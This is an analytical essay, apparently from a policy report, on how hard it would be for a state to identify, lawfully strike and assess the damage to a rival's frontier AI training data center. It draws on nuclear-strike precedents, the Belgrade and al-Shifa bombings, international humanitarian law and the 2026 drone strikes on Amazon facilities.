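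AI data centers are easier to find than many nuclear facilities. The Stanford project describes the visible signs of nuclear weapons work as subtle, deliberately obscured and different at every site. Syria could disguise al Kibar with thin walls and an underground tank. Similar measures would not hide a frontier data center, which needs much more power and cooling.

The purpose of a nuclear site was easier to identify than that of a data center. At al Kibar, analysts could rule out innocent explanations until only plutonium production was left. A data center always has a credible innocent explanation, because the chips used for training can also serve ordinary customers. The better parallel is the baby milk factory at Abu Ghurayb, where the building looked the same whether it made infant formula or biological weapons.

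Heat reveals more about a reactor than about a data center. The Stanford researchers combined thermal images with ordinary ones and open sources, and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. When analysts already know that a reactor is designed to make plutonium, most of what they want to know is whether it is running. The same finding about a data center would show only that somebody is using it.

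Uranium is also easier to track than AI, at least in principle, because it is rare and heavy, and moving it out of a site like Fordow leaves less there. Even so, the world lost track of Iran's stockpile after years of inspections. Copies of a checkpoint can be in ten cities at once, and making them leaves the original intact. Chips can't be copied, but companies own millions of them, and no inspector has ever counted them site by site. An attacker would therefore start out knowing less about a rival's AI program than the IAEA knew about Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, and probably less than the IAEA knows now.

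There are also many more possible sites to consider for AI training than for a nuclear program. In Iran, the IAEA had 13 undamaged declared facilities and three bombed sites to deal with. Epoch AI's directory already lists 99 AI data centers and is far from complete. In 1991, planners working with a list of 21 sites missed a great deal in Iraq, even though the country's nuclear research center was well known.

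Analysts would also have less time to study each AI training run, since six years is long enough for 24 consecutive runs of 90 days each. They wouldn't have to start again with every run, because the buildings stay where they are and a good source could report on several runs. But they would get no warning from construction before a run in a finished building, whereas at al Kibar the last visible step in construction showed the attackers that the reactor might soon start.

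Osirak and al Kibar were also unusually good targets because neither country had a second reactor of the same kind. Iraq needed years to develop an alternative. An AI company might be able to resume its run on another cluster much sooner. If it couldn't, its government might do as Iraq did and start again in secret.

A government that bombed a data center would probably have to defend its evidence in public immediately. After the strike on al Kibar, Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and the United States kept quiet for seven months because officials feared that publicity would pressure Syria to retaliate. Secrecy was possible because the site was in a remote desert and not yet operating. An attack on a large commercial data center could cut off its customers within seconds.

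The other government's intentions were the hardest thing to judge in the nuclear cases, and even with the photographs from al Kibar, analysts could judge them with only low confidence. Intentions might matter less in an AI strike, because under MAIM the threat applies to any project close to superintelligence. But the attacker would have to judge what an unfinished model will be able to do, whereas analysts in 2007 could at least predict what a finished reactor would produce.

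## How likely is a strike on the wrong site?

Israel bombed the intended building at both Osirak and al Kibar. But a training run could be in any of hundreds of data centers that look much the same from outside. With only one right site among so many, even an accurate test will mostly flag wrong ones.

### How many sites look alike?

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. This total adds 110 to 225 sites above 100 MW, a range based largely on what the big technology companies report, to 225 to 1,100 sites between 10 and 100 MW. It probably misses many sites, especially in China.

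Newer counts are higher, though they don't use the same 10 MW threshold. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) counts 1,360 large data centers that hyperscale companies (the biggest cloud and internet firms) ran at the end of 2025. Those sites had only 48% of the world's data center capacity, so the count probably leaves out many other large sites. By August 2026, these companies had another 915 in planning or development, according to the group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026).

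*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) used satellite images to check a list of 403 sites. Their median capacity was 36 MW, and 142 of them were in Virginia. A spy who learned only that a training run was in Virginia would still have 142 buildings or campuses to search, plus any the list missed.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, inventoried 9,946 data centers worldwide and found good site-level evidence of AI use at only 181. They don't assume the other 9,765 are free of AI, because published records rarely show what a data center is used for. They also trained a model to pick out likely AI sites by features such as power capacity and liquid cooling, but they describe it as a screening tool, not a definitive classifier.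 Most of the 9,946 are probably too small for a frontier run, but an attacker couldn't rule out a large one just because no public record mentions AI.

Cryptocurrency mines are also halls full of hot computers. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), a report by the US Energy Information Administration, counts 137 of them in the United States. The agency knew the maximum power of only 101, which averaged about 102 MW. Two mines on the site of a former aluminum smelter in Texas could each draw up to 500 MW. The agency had both location and capacity data for only 52 of the 137, even though it was counting mines in its own country. It explains that mines vary greatly in size, often move to find cheaper electricity, and seldom publish clear figures on their power use.

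Koopmanschap and Barten add smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital and university campuses to the list of sites with a steady load of about 10 MW. Photographs would rule out most of these, but an analyst working from electricity records would have to consider them all.

An attacker that is sure which country the run is in can shorten the list. *Compute at Scale* estimated that about 20% of the world's data centers were in China, which would be 265 of the 1,325 at the top of its range. But Chinese companies also rent machines abroad, so the right site might not be in China. A thousand candidates is a reasonable round number for an example, though the true number could be several times higher or lower.

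### What is a positive result worth?

Suppose one of 1,000 sites hosts the run, and a test flags the right site 95% of the time but also flags 5% of the others. On average it will flag about 50 wrong sites, so the chance that a flagged site is the right one is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.9%

The attacker then applies a second, independent test to the flagged sites, which flags the true site 90% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Finally, a human source points to one of the remaining candidates. The source names the true site 80% of the time and any given wrong site 1% of the time.

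| Evidence so far | Chance the right site is still on the list | Average number of wrong sites left | Chance that a listed site is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 999 | 0.1% |
| First test | 95% | 50 | 2% |
| Second test | 86% | 5 | 15% |
| Human source | 68% | 0.05 | 93% |

The same result follows from multiplying the odds by the ratio of each method's two rates:

(1 ÷ 999) × (95 ÷ 5) × (90 ÷ 10) × (80 ÷ 1) ≈ 13.7

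Odds of 13.7 to 1 equal a probability of 93%. The source contributes the most to this figure because he rarely names a wrong site. If he named a given wrong site 5% of the time instead of 1%, the probability would fall to 73%.

The probability of having the right site also depends on the number of candidates. The same evidence would give only 58% if all 9,946 data centers in the inventory by Xie and colleagues were candidates, but 99% if there were only 140, the central estimate in *Compute at Scale* for sites above 100 MW. An attacker could shorten the list by assuming that a frontier run needs one very large site. But if the company had split the run among smaller sites, the list would include none of them, and further testing of the listed sites would not find them.

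The 93% applies only to a site that passes every test. The right site fails at least one of them 32% of the time, which would usually leave the attacker with no candidate. Officials determined to act might then relax the criteria until some site passed, and that site would probably be the wrong one.

An attacker that is 93% sure of a site still has a 7% chance of bombing the wrong one. If it had to destroy three clusters to stop the run, and was 93% sure of each, it would have about a 20% chance of hitting at least one wrong site, assuming the errors were independent.

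### When the evidence shares a flaw

Multiplying the odds in this way works only if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose the first test examines cooling equipment and the second measures power use. Both respond to a site's size, so if one wrongly flags a large site, the other probably will too. If the second test flags 60% of the first test's false positives instead of 10%, a site flagged by both has less than a 3% chance of being the right one. The human source then raises that chance to 70% instead of 93%.

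The source may not be independent either. His handlers might accidentally reveal which building interests them, or he might repeat a rumor that began with a news story about the same satellite images. If he confirmed 30% of the wrong sites that passed the first two tests, the final figure would be 31% if those tests were independent and 7% if they overlapped. An analyst who multiplied the original rates would still report 93%.

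A rival can exploit this step by making several methods agree on the wrong site, without having to defeat every method. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival controls the human source and uses him to name a decoy that passes both tests. The chance that the named site is right then falls from 93% to 81%. More satellite images wouldn't help much, because the rival would have chosen a decoy that looks right in them. The attacker also has no good way to check the 10% estimate.

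Shared expectations can do similar damage without any deception, as in the case of Iraq's missing weapons in 2003.

### The wrong building in Belgrade

An attacker can bomb the wrong building, bomb the right building but misjudge what its computers are doing, or correctly identify a training run but also destroy many other customers' machines. The best-documented case of a wrong building is the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States bombed on May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The attack killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav military agency.

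The official American account, reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015), attributes the bombing to three failures. The technique for locating the headquarters was "severely flawed", because an officer tried to work out its position from its street address using a method meant for navigating with a map. The embassy had moved in 1996, but none of the databases used to check the target had its new location. The review process caught neither mistake.

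The directorate was the only target the CIA selected in the whole campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). In *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (1999), Tenet told Congress that the agency had no procedural guidelines for its officers involved in targeting. A strike on an AI data center could involve similar inexperience, because the analysts who know most about AI have probably never chosen a bombing target.

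The case also shows why several checks may be little better than one. The reviewers consulted more than one database, but they could not have learned from any of them that the embassy was there. Records of data centers could easily all have the same gap, especially since the buildings are going up quickly and companies can move into them without any visible change.

China initially rejected the American explanation, arguing that US weapons technology was too advanced for such an accident. A country whose civilian data center was bombed might reason the same way, especially if the attacker had just boasted about the quality of its intelligence.

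### The right building but a disputed use in Sudan

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two US embassies in East Africa less than two weeks earlier. The missiles hit the intended building, which American officials had linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample, collected near the factory, that reportedly contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

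The factory produced medicines. American officials learned only after the attack who owned it, and in 1999 the government unfroze the owner's assets instead of defending its decision in court. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) says that President Bill Clinton and his senior advisers still thought they had been right, citing the soil sample, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The US government never conceded a mistake, so al-Shifa is a less certain example than Belgrade.

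Even if the laboratory analyzed the soil correctly, one sample couldn't show that the factory had made the chemical. Evidence of training has a similar weakness, because a data center's regular power swings may come from a synchronized job other than training.

A data center's use can also change more easily than a factory's, since the same cluster can switch between training and inference. *Compute at Scale* says that in 2023 data centers used only for AI training were uncommon. An attacker could be right about the building, the owner and the chips, and still destroy a cluster that was answering customers' questions. If an attacker were 93% sure of the building and 80% sure that the run was there at the time of the attack, it would have a 74% chance of being right about both.

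### The right run with other tenants

An attacker could correctly identify both the building and the training run and still destroy services it did not want to harm. *Compute at Scale* lists medical information, tax software, online banking, stock exchanges, email and video calls among the services that data centers host. Governments use commercial data centers too. Amazon, for example, has a separate cloud service for US government agencies and their contractors.

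Shared buildings are common. Synergy Research Group's figures imply that about 40% of the world's data center capacity is in buildings that the company using them doesn't own. Half of that capacity is colocation space, and hyperscale companies lease the other half. The largest training runs tend to be at sites that one company controls, but *Compute at Scale* notes that an AI cluster probably takes up only part of a larger data center. Even a site with one owner may serve thousands of cloud customers.

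These customers would be very hard to list from outside. *Compute at Scale* points out that cloud customers usually don't know where their data center is. A hospital may therefore not know that its records are in the same building as a frontier training run. The attacker's list of protected places would probably include the hospital but not the data center it depends on.

The harm from the loss would depend on the customers' backups. A large bank probably keeps copies in several places and might suffer only a short interruption, while a small clinic could lose access to its records for days. Foreign backups might help less in China. *Compute at Scale* explains that Chinese law requires companies to store citizens' data in the country, and that restrictions on cross-border internet traffic give them another reason to host services there.

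On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said Iran targeted one of the sites, in Bahrain, because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Even if that was true, the water could have damaged the servers of customers with no connection to the military.

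### What the law requires

The main written rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. China is a party to it. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 52 permits attacks only on military objectives. A building qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. When there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume it is civilian. The article's examples are places of worship, homes and schools, but the presumption would seem to cover an ordinary commercial data center too.

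Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

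Neither article specifies how sure an attacker must be. A 15% chance of having the right site would surely be too low. It is harder to say whether 93% would be enough, because lawyers consider urgency and possible harm as well as the strength of the evidence. A government that has watched a building for months can feasibly check much more than a soldier under fire. The US military long disputed the presumption of civilian status, but since 2023 the Defense Department's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective.

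The definition of a military objective leaves room for disagreement about data centers. The case for counting a site is fairly strong if it currently runs a military's targeting software, but more doubtful if it is still training a commercial model. A government could argue that a building's intended purpose counts, and that it wouldn't have to wait for a weapons factory to produce its first weapon before attacking it. A critic could answer that the military advantage must be definite, and that nobody knows what the unfinished model will be able to do. The United States also defines military objectives more broadly than many other countries do, and includes some economic targets that help sustain a war.

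Lawyers disagree about how to treat a site that a military tenant shares with others. One view is that the military tenant can make the whole building a military objective, so harm to the other tenants matters only in judging whether the attack is excessive. Another is that an attacker must treat clearly separate halls as separate objects if it can strike one without striking the others. Lawyers also disagree about how much indirect harm to count, such as a patient who dies because a distant hospital has lost its records.

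The status of civilian data is also disputed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not consider data an "object" under these rules. Others think this leaves essential records with too little protection. The dispute matters less for a missile strike than for a cyberattack that erases files, because servers are undoubtedly objects. But it could still affect how much weight a lawyer gives to the records lost with them.

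These rules govern how a state conducts an attack. Before a first strike in peacetime, it would also need a legal basis for using force. The UN Charter recognizes self-defense against an armed attack and authorization by the Security Council. A training run is not an armed attack, so the attacker would have to rely on the much disputed argument that self-defense covers anticipated attacks.

A failure to verify a target may not lead to a prosecution. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recommended against investigating the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the aircrew had received the wrong target and senior commanders had relied on wrong information from another agency. The United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage to the embassy and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

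## How would the attacker know what a strike had achieved?

A state that bombed the right building would still have to work out how much it had set back the rival's AI program. American military doctrine divides damage assessment into three levels. Physical damage is what the weapons did to the building and its contents. Functional damage is the loss of the site's ability to do things such as train a model. The third level is the effect on the whole system the site belonged to, here the rival's AI program.

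The attacker's confidence usually falls from each level to the next. It knows where the building is and may be able to photograph it the same day. It has to infer the loss of function from the likely condition of equipment hidden under a roof or rubble. The effect on the program depends largely on things that were never at the site, such as spare machines and copies of files, some of which may be in places the attacker doesn't know about. Israel's 1981 raid clearly destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but historians still disagree about whether it kept Iraq from a bomb or pushed it toward one.

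### The dispute over Iran

On June 22, 2025, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's program. Within 24 hours, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) produced a classified report that suggested the strikes had set the program back only a few months, according to two people familiar with the report (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025).

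Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* summarizes press accounts of the DIA's reasons. The bombs had sealed the entrances to two of the sites without collapsing the underground buildings, and Iran had reportedly moved much of its enriched uranium beforehand. The DIA had low confidence in this early estimate and had not coordinated it with the other intelligence agencies.

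Two days later, the CIA's *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. It cited new intelligence from a "historically reliable" source or method, which it didn't describe. Ratcliffe later explained to lawmakers that the strikes had destroyed the plant that turned enriched uranium into metal, a key step in making a bomb, according to Journal-News' *CIA chief told lawmakers Iran nuclear program set back years*. He also said that most of the enriched uranium was probably under rubble at Isfahan and Fordow. An official argued that even if the uranium was intact, Iran could not build a bomb for years without the metal plant.

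The DIA and the CIA did not necessarily contradict each other, as Just Security points out. A country may need years to rebuild three facilities but only months to resume its program, if it can manage without some of them. Ratcliffe's argument about the metal plant is stronger than the one about rebuilding, because it concerns a step Iran can't skip. But it depends on Iran having no second plant of this kind and being unable to build one quickly.

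IAEA chief Rafael Grossi took a position between the two. The White House's *Experts Agree* (2025) quoted him in support of its claim that the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. Grossi had said the centrifuges could no longer be working, because they are precise machines and the vibration from such powerful bombs was enough to destroy them. He had not seen the centrifuges, but it was reasonable to infer from the physical damage that they no longer worked. That inference didn't cover the uranium, however, and Newsday quotes him as saying that the damage was severe but "not total". Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) lists him among those whose remarks suggested a setback of only months.

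Israel claimed the program had been set back many years. In Iran, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the sites were badly damaged, but the Supreme Leader said Trump had exaggerated. A government that has just been bombed may understate the damage to look strong or overstate it to discourage another attack. Just Security adds that Iran's leaders may not have known the full extent of the damage, or that their officers may have misled them. Even an intercepted private conversation between the leaders could therefore have been wrong.

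American agencies later settled on an estimate closer to the DIA's. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports, citing three unnamed sources, that before June 2025 the agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes that month, they raised this to between nine months and a year, an increase of roughly six months. Two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change the estimate, partly because the new attacks concentrated on conventional military targets.

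This estimate is of how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. The agencies gave about the same figure in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, so they apparently didn't think Iran had made much progress in between. A supporter of the strikes could count those months as part of the delay, but Iran might not have built a bomb in that time anyway. The estimate may also have stayed the same because the agencies had learned little new.

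By December 2026 the physical damage was fairly clear. Reuters describes Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged, except for the one at Isfahan, which has not been inspected. Few outsiders seem to think the other plants still work, although Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

The effect on Iran's nuclear program is still uncertain, mainly because nobody outside the country can account for the uranium. In February, the IAEA saw activity in commercial satellite images of Natanz, Fordow and the Isfahan tunnels but couldn't confirm its purpose, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

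### What outsiders learned about Amazon's data centers

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 are the best available evidence of what outsiders can learn about damage to such sites. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says they may have been the first wartime attacks on data centers.

Most of the public information about the physical damage came from Amazon. On the first day, the company said only that "objects" had hit a data center in the UAE and caused a fire, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. A day later it confirmed that they were drones. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) quotes a statement on Amazon's public status page that drones had directly struck two sites in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. News outlets around the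 world repeated this statement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some also changed the details. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), for example, reports that drones or missiles struck all three.

The loss of function was easier to check independently, because customers could see that banking, payment and food delivery services had stopped. But an outage can make the physical damage look worse than it is. Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) says that power at one UAE site was deliberately shut off for a time after the fire, which would also have stopped any undamaged machines there.

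Amazon divides its UAE data centers into three zones. On March 3, two were still significantly impaired while the third was working normally, according to Nation Thailand. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company expected a "prolonged" recovery. *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* says the interruptions lasted at least ten days, but it is a secondary account and doesn't show when the sites were fully repaired.

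The return of a service also would not have shown that the building hosting it was working again. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* says Amazon advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere. A bank whose app came back after a few days might have been running it on computers in another country.

Iran said it attacked the Bahrain site because the site supported the US military. The military used Amazon's cloud, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it didn't disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. The public therefore knew roughly what had happened to the buildings and services, but not whether Iran had achieved its stated aim.

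An attacker would probably learn less about the effects of a strike on a site used only for training. Amazon had to explain the outages to its customers, but a developer training a secret model has no customers on those machines and could stay silent.

### What a destroyed hall doesn't show

Satellite images would show a collapsed roof or burnt-out cooling equipment at a data center. If infrared images taken over several nights also showed that the site had gone cold, the attacker could be fairly sure that training there had stopped.

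The attacker would know less about the chips. Grossi could infer that the centrifuges were broken because they spin at very high speed and strong vibration wrecks them. Accelerators have no parts that spin like this, so those in an undamaged hall next to the explosion might still work. If the strike destroyed only the power supply or the cooling, the site would go as cold as if the chips had been destroyed, but most of them might be intact.

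The rival could then move the chips to another building. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 metric tons, or roughly 80 truckloads of 20 tons each. Satellites might photograph some of the trucks, but the images wouldn't show whether they were carrying working servers or scrap. Analysts had the same difficulty with the truck that entered the tunnel at Isfahan.

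The attacker might never know whether a checkpoint survived somewhere else, because nothing at the site would show it. The developer could find out within hours by loading its latest copy.

The attacker would also struggle to see the run restart. The developer would probably use a data center that was already busy, where total power and heat might hardly change. Even a fast power meter couldn't show which model was being trained.

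Human sources could answer these questions, but the strike might have killed them or led the rival to expose them.

### How late would the run finish?

Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and a strike destroys the cluster on day 60. The developer later resumes the run on substitute chips of the same type. If the speed of training is proportional to the number of chips, the delay in days is

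delay = 60 + wait + (100 − checkpoint day) × (100,000 ÷ substitute chips) − 100

The wait is the time until the substitute chips are ready, and the checkpoint day is zero if no checkpoint survived. With a checkpoint from day 58 and 80,000 substitute chips ready after 14 days, the delay is

60 + 14 + 42 × 1.25 − 100 = 26.5 days

The table shows how the delay changes under other assumptions.

| Surviving checkpoint | Substitute chips | Ready after | Delay |
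|---|---|---|---|
| Day 58 | 80,000 | 14 days | 27 days |
| Day 58 | 40,000 | 14 days | 79 days |
| None | 80,000 | 14 days | 99 days |
| Day 58 | 100,000 | 365 days | 367 days |
| None | 100,000 | 365 days | 425 days |

The supply of substitute chips affects the delay most. Losing every checkpoint adds about 72 days to the first case, while waiting a year for chips adds about 340, even if the full 100,000 then arrive. A very small supply can delay the run more than a year's wait does. If the developer had only 10,000 chips after 14 days, the run would finish 394 days late.

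The developer can also protect its checkpoints much more easily than it can keep spare chips, because copying a checkpoint to another city takes minutes. An attacker should therefore assume that a recent checkpoint will survive, and focus on finding out how many suitable chips the rival could use and how soon.

All five cases would look the same from above for the first two weeks, with a ruined cluster and no replacement running. If the attacker thought the first and fourth cases equally likely, the expected delay would be 197 days, but this would be a poor basis for planning because the actual delay would be about a month or a year.

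The attacker would also have to decide quickly whether to strike again. In the first case the run finishes 67 days after the strike, and full damage assessments typically take weeks, according to Just Security. If the attacker waits for a reliable assessment, the rival may finish the model before a second strike. An attacker that acts sooner may have to choose the second target on weaker evidence than it had for the first, because the run would have only just moved.

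The setback to the program can also differ from the delay to a single run. The substitute chips have to come from other work, so later models may be delayed too. Suppose the rival had a million chips and lost 100,000. If its total was growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which worldwide quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown, it would be back to a million in about six weeks. Export controls could make recovery much slower in China.

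### How long does rebuilding take?

If the rival had no other suitable building, the delay would depend on how fast it could construct one. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months for most data centers. Individual sites are broadly consistent with this:

- At Google's campus in Omaha, 29 months passed between land clearing and the estimated opening of the first building.
- At Huawei's site in Horinger, cooling fans were turning about 20 months after the ceremony that marked the start of construction.
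- The first phase of Envision's campus in Ulanqab took about 15 months.

Converting an existing building can be much faster. xAI says it built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days inside a former factory. If the hall, power and cooling are already in place, installing the chips can take only weeks, as CoreWeave has shown.

Based on these times, losing a building would delay the rival by roughly two and a half years at most, as long as the rival can get chips and the attacker doesn't strike again. Rebuilding could be quicker than building from scratch if the foundations and the power connection survived, or slower if the rival had to clear a lot of rubble and wait for large transformers.

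A Chinese developer would not necessarily wait longer for replacement chips than for construction. Huawei shipped about 812,000 accelerators in 2025, so replacing 100,000 lost chips would take a little over six weeks of its output, or more if the lost chips were faster than Huawei's. Other customers would be waiting for the same chips, but the government could put the developer first. Replacing smuggled Nvidia chips with more of the same might take longer.

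Satellites can follow rebuilding better than any other part of the recovery, because new foundations, roofs and cooling equipment are visible. But the time spent rebuilding could be a misleading measure of the delay to the training run. The rival might take two years to rebuild its data center but finish the run only 27 days late on other machines. And if no rebuilding began, the attacker couldn't tell from the empty site whether the rival had given up or no longer needed the building.
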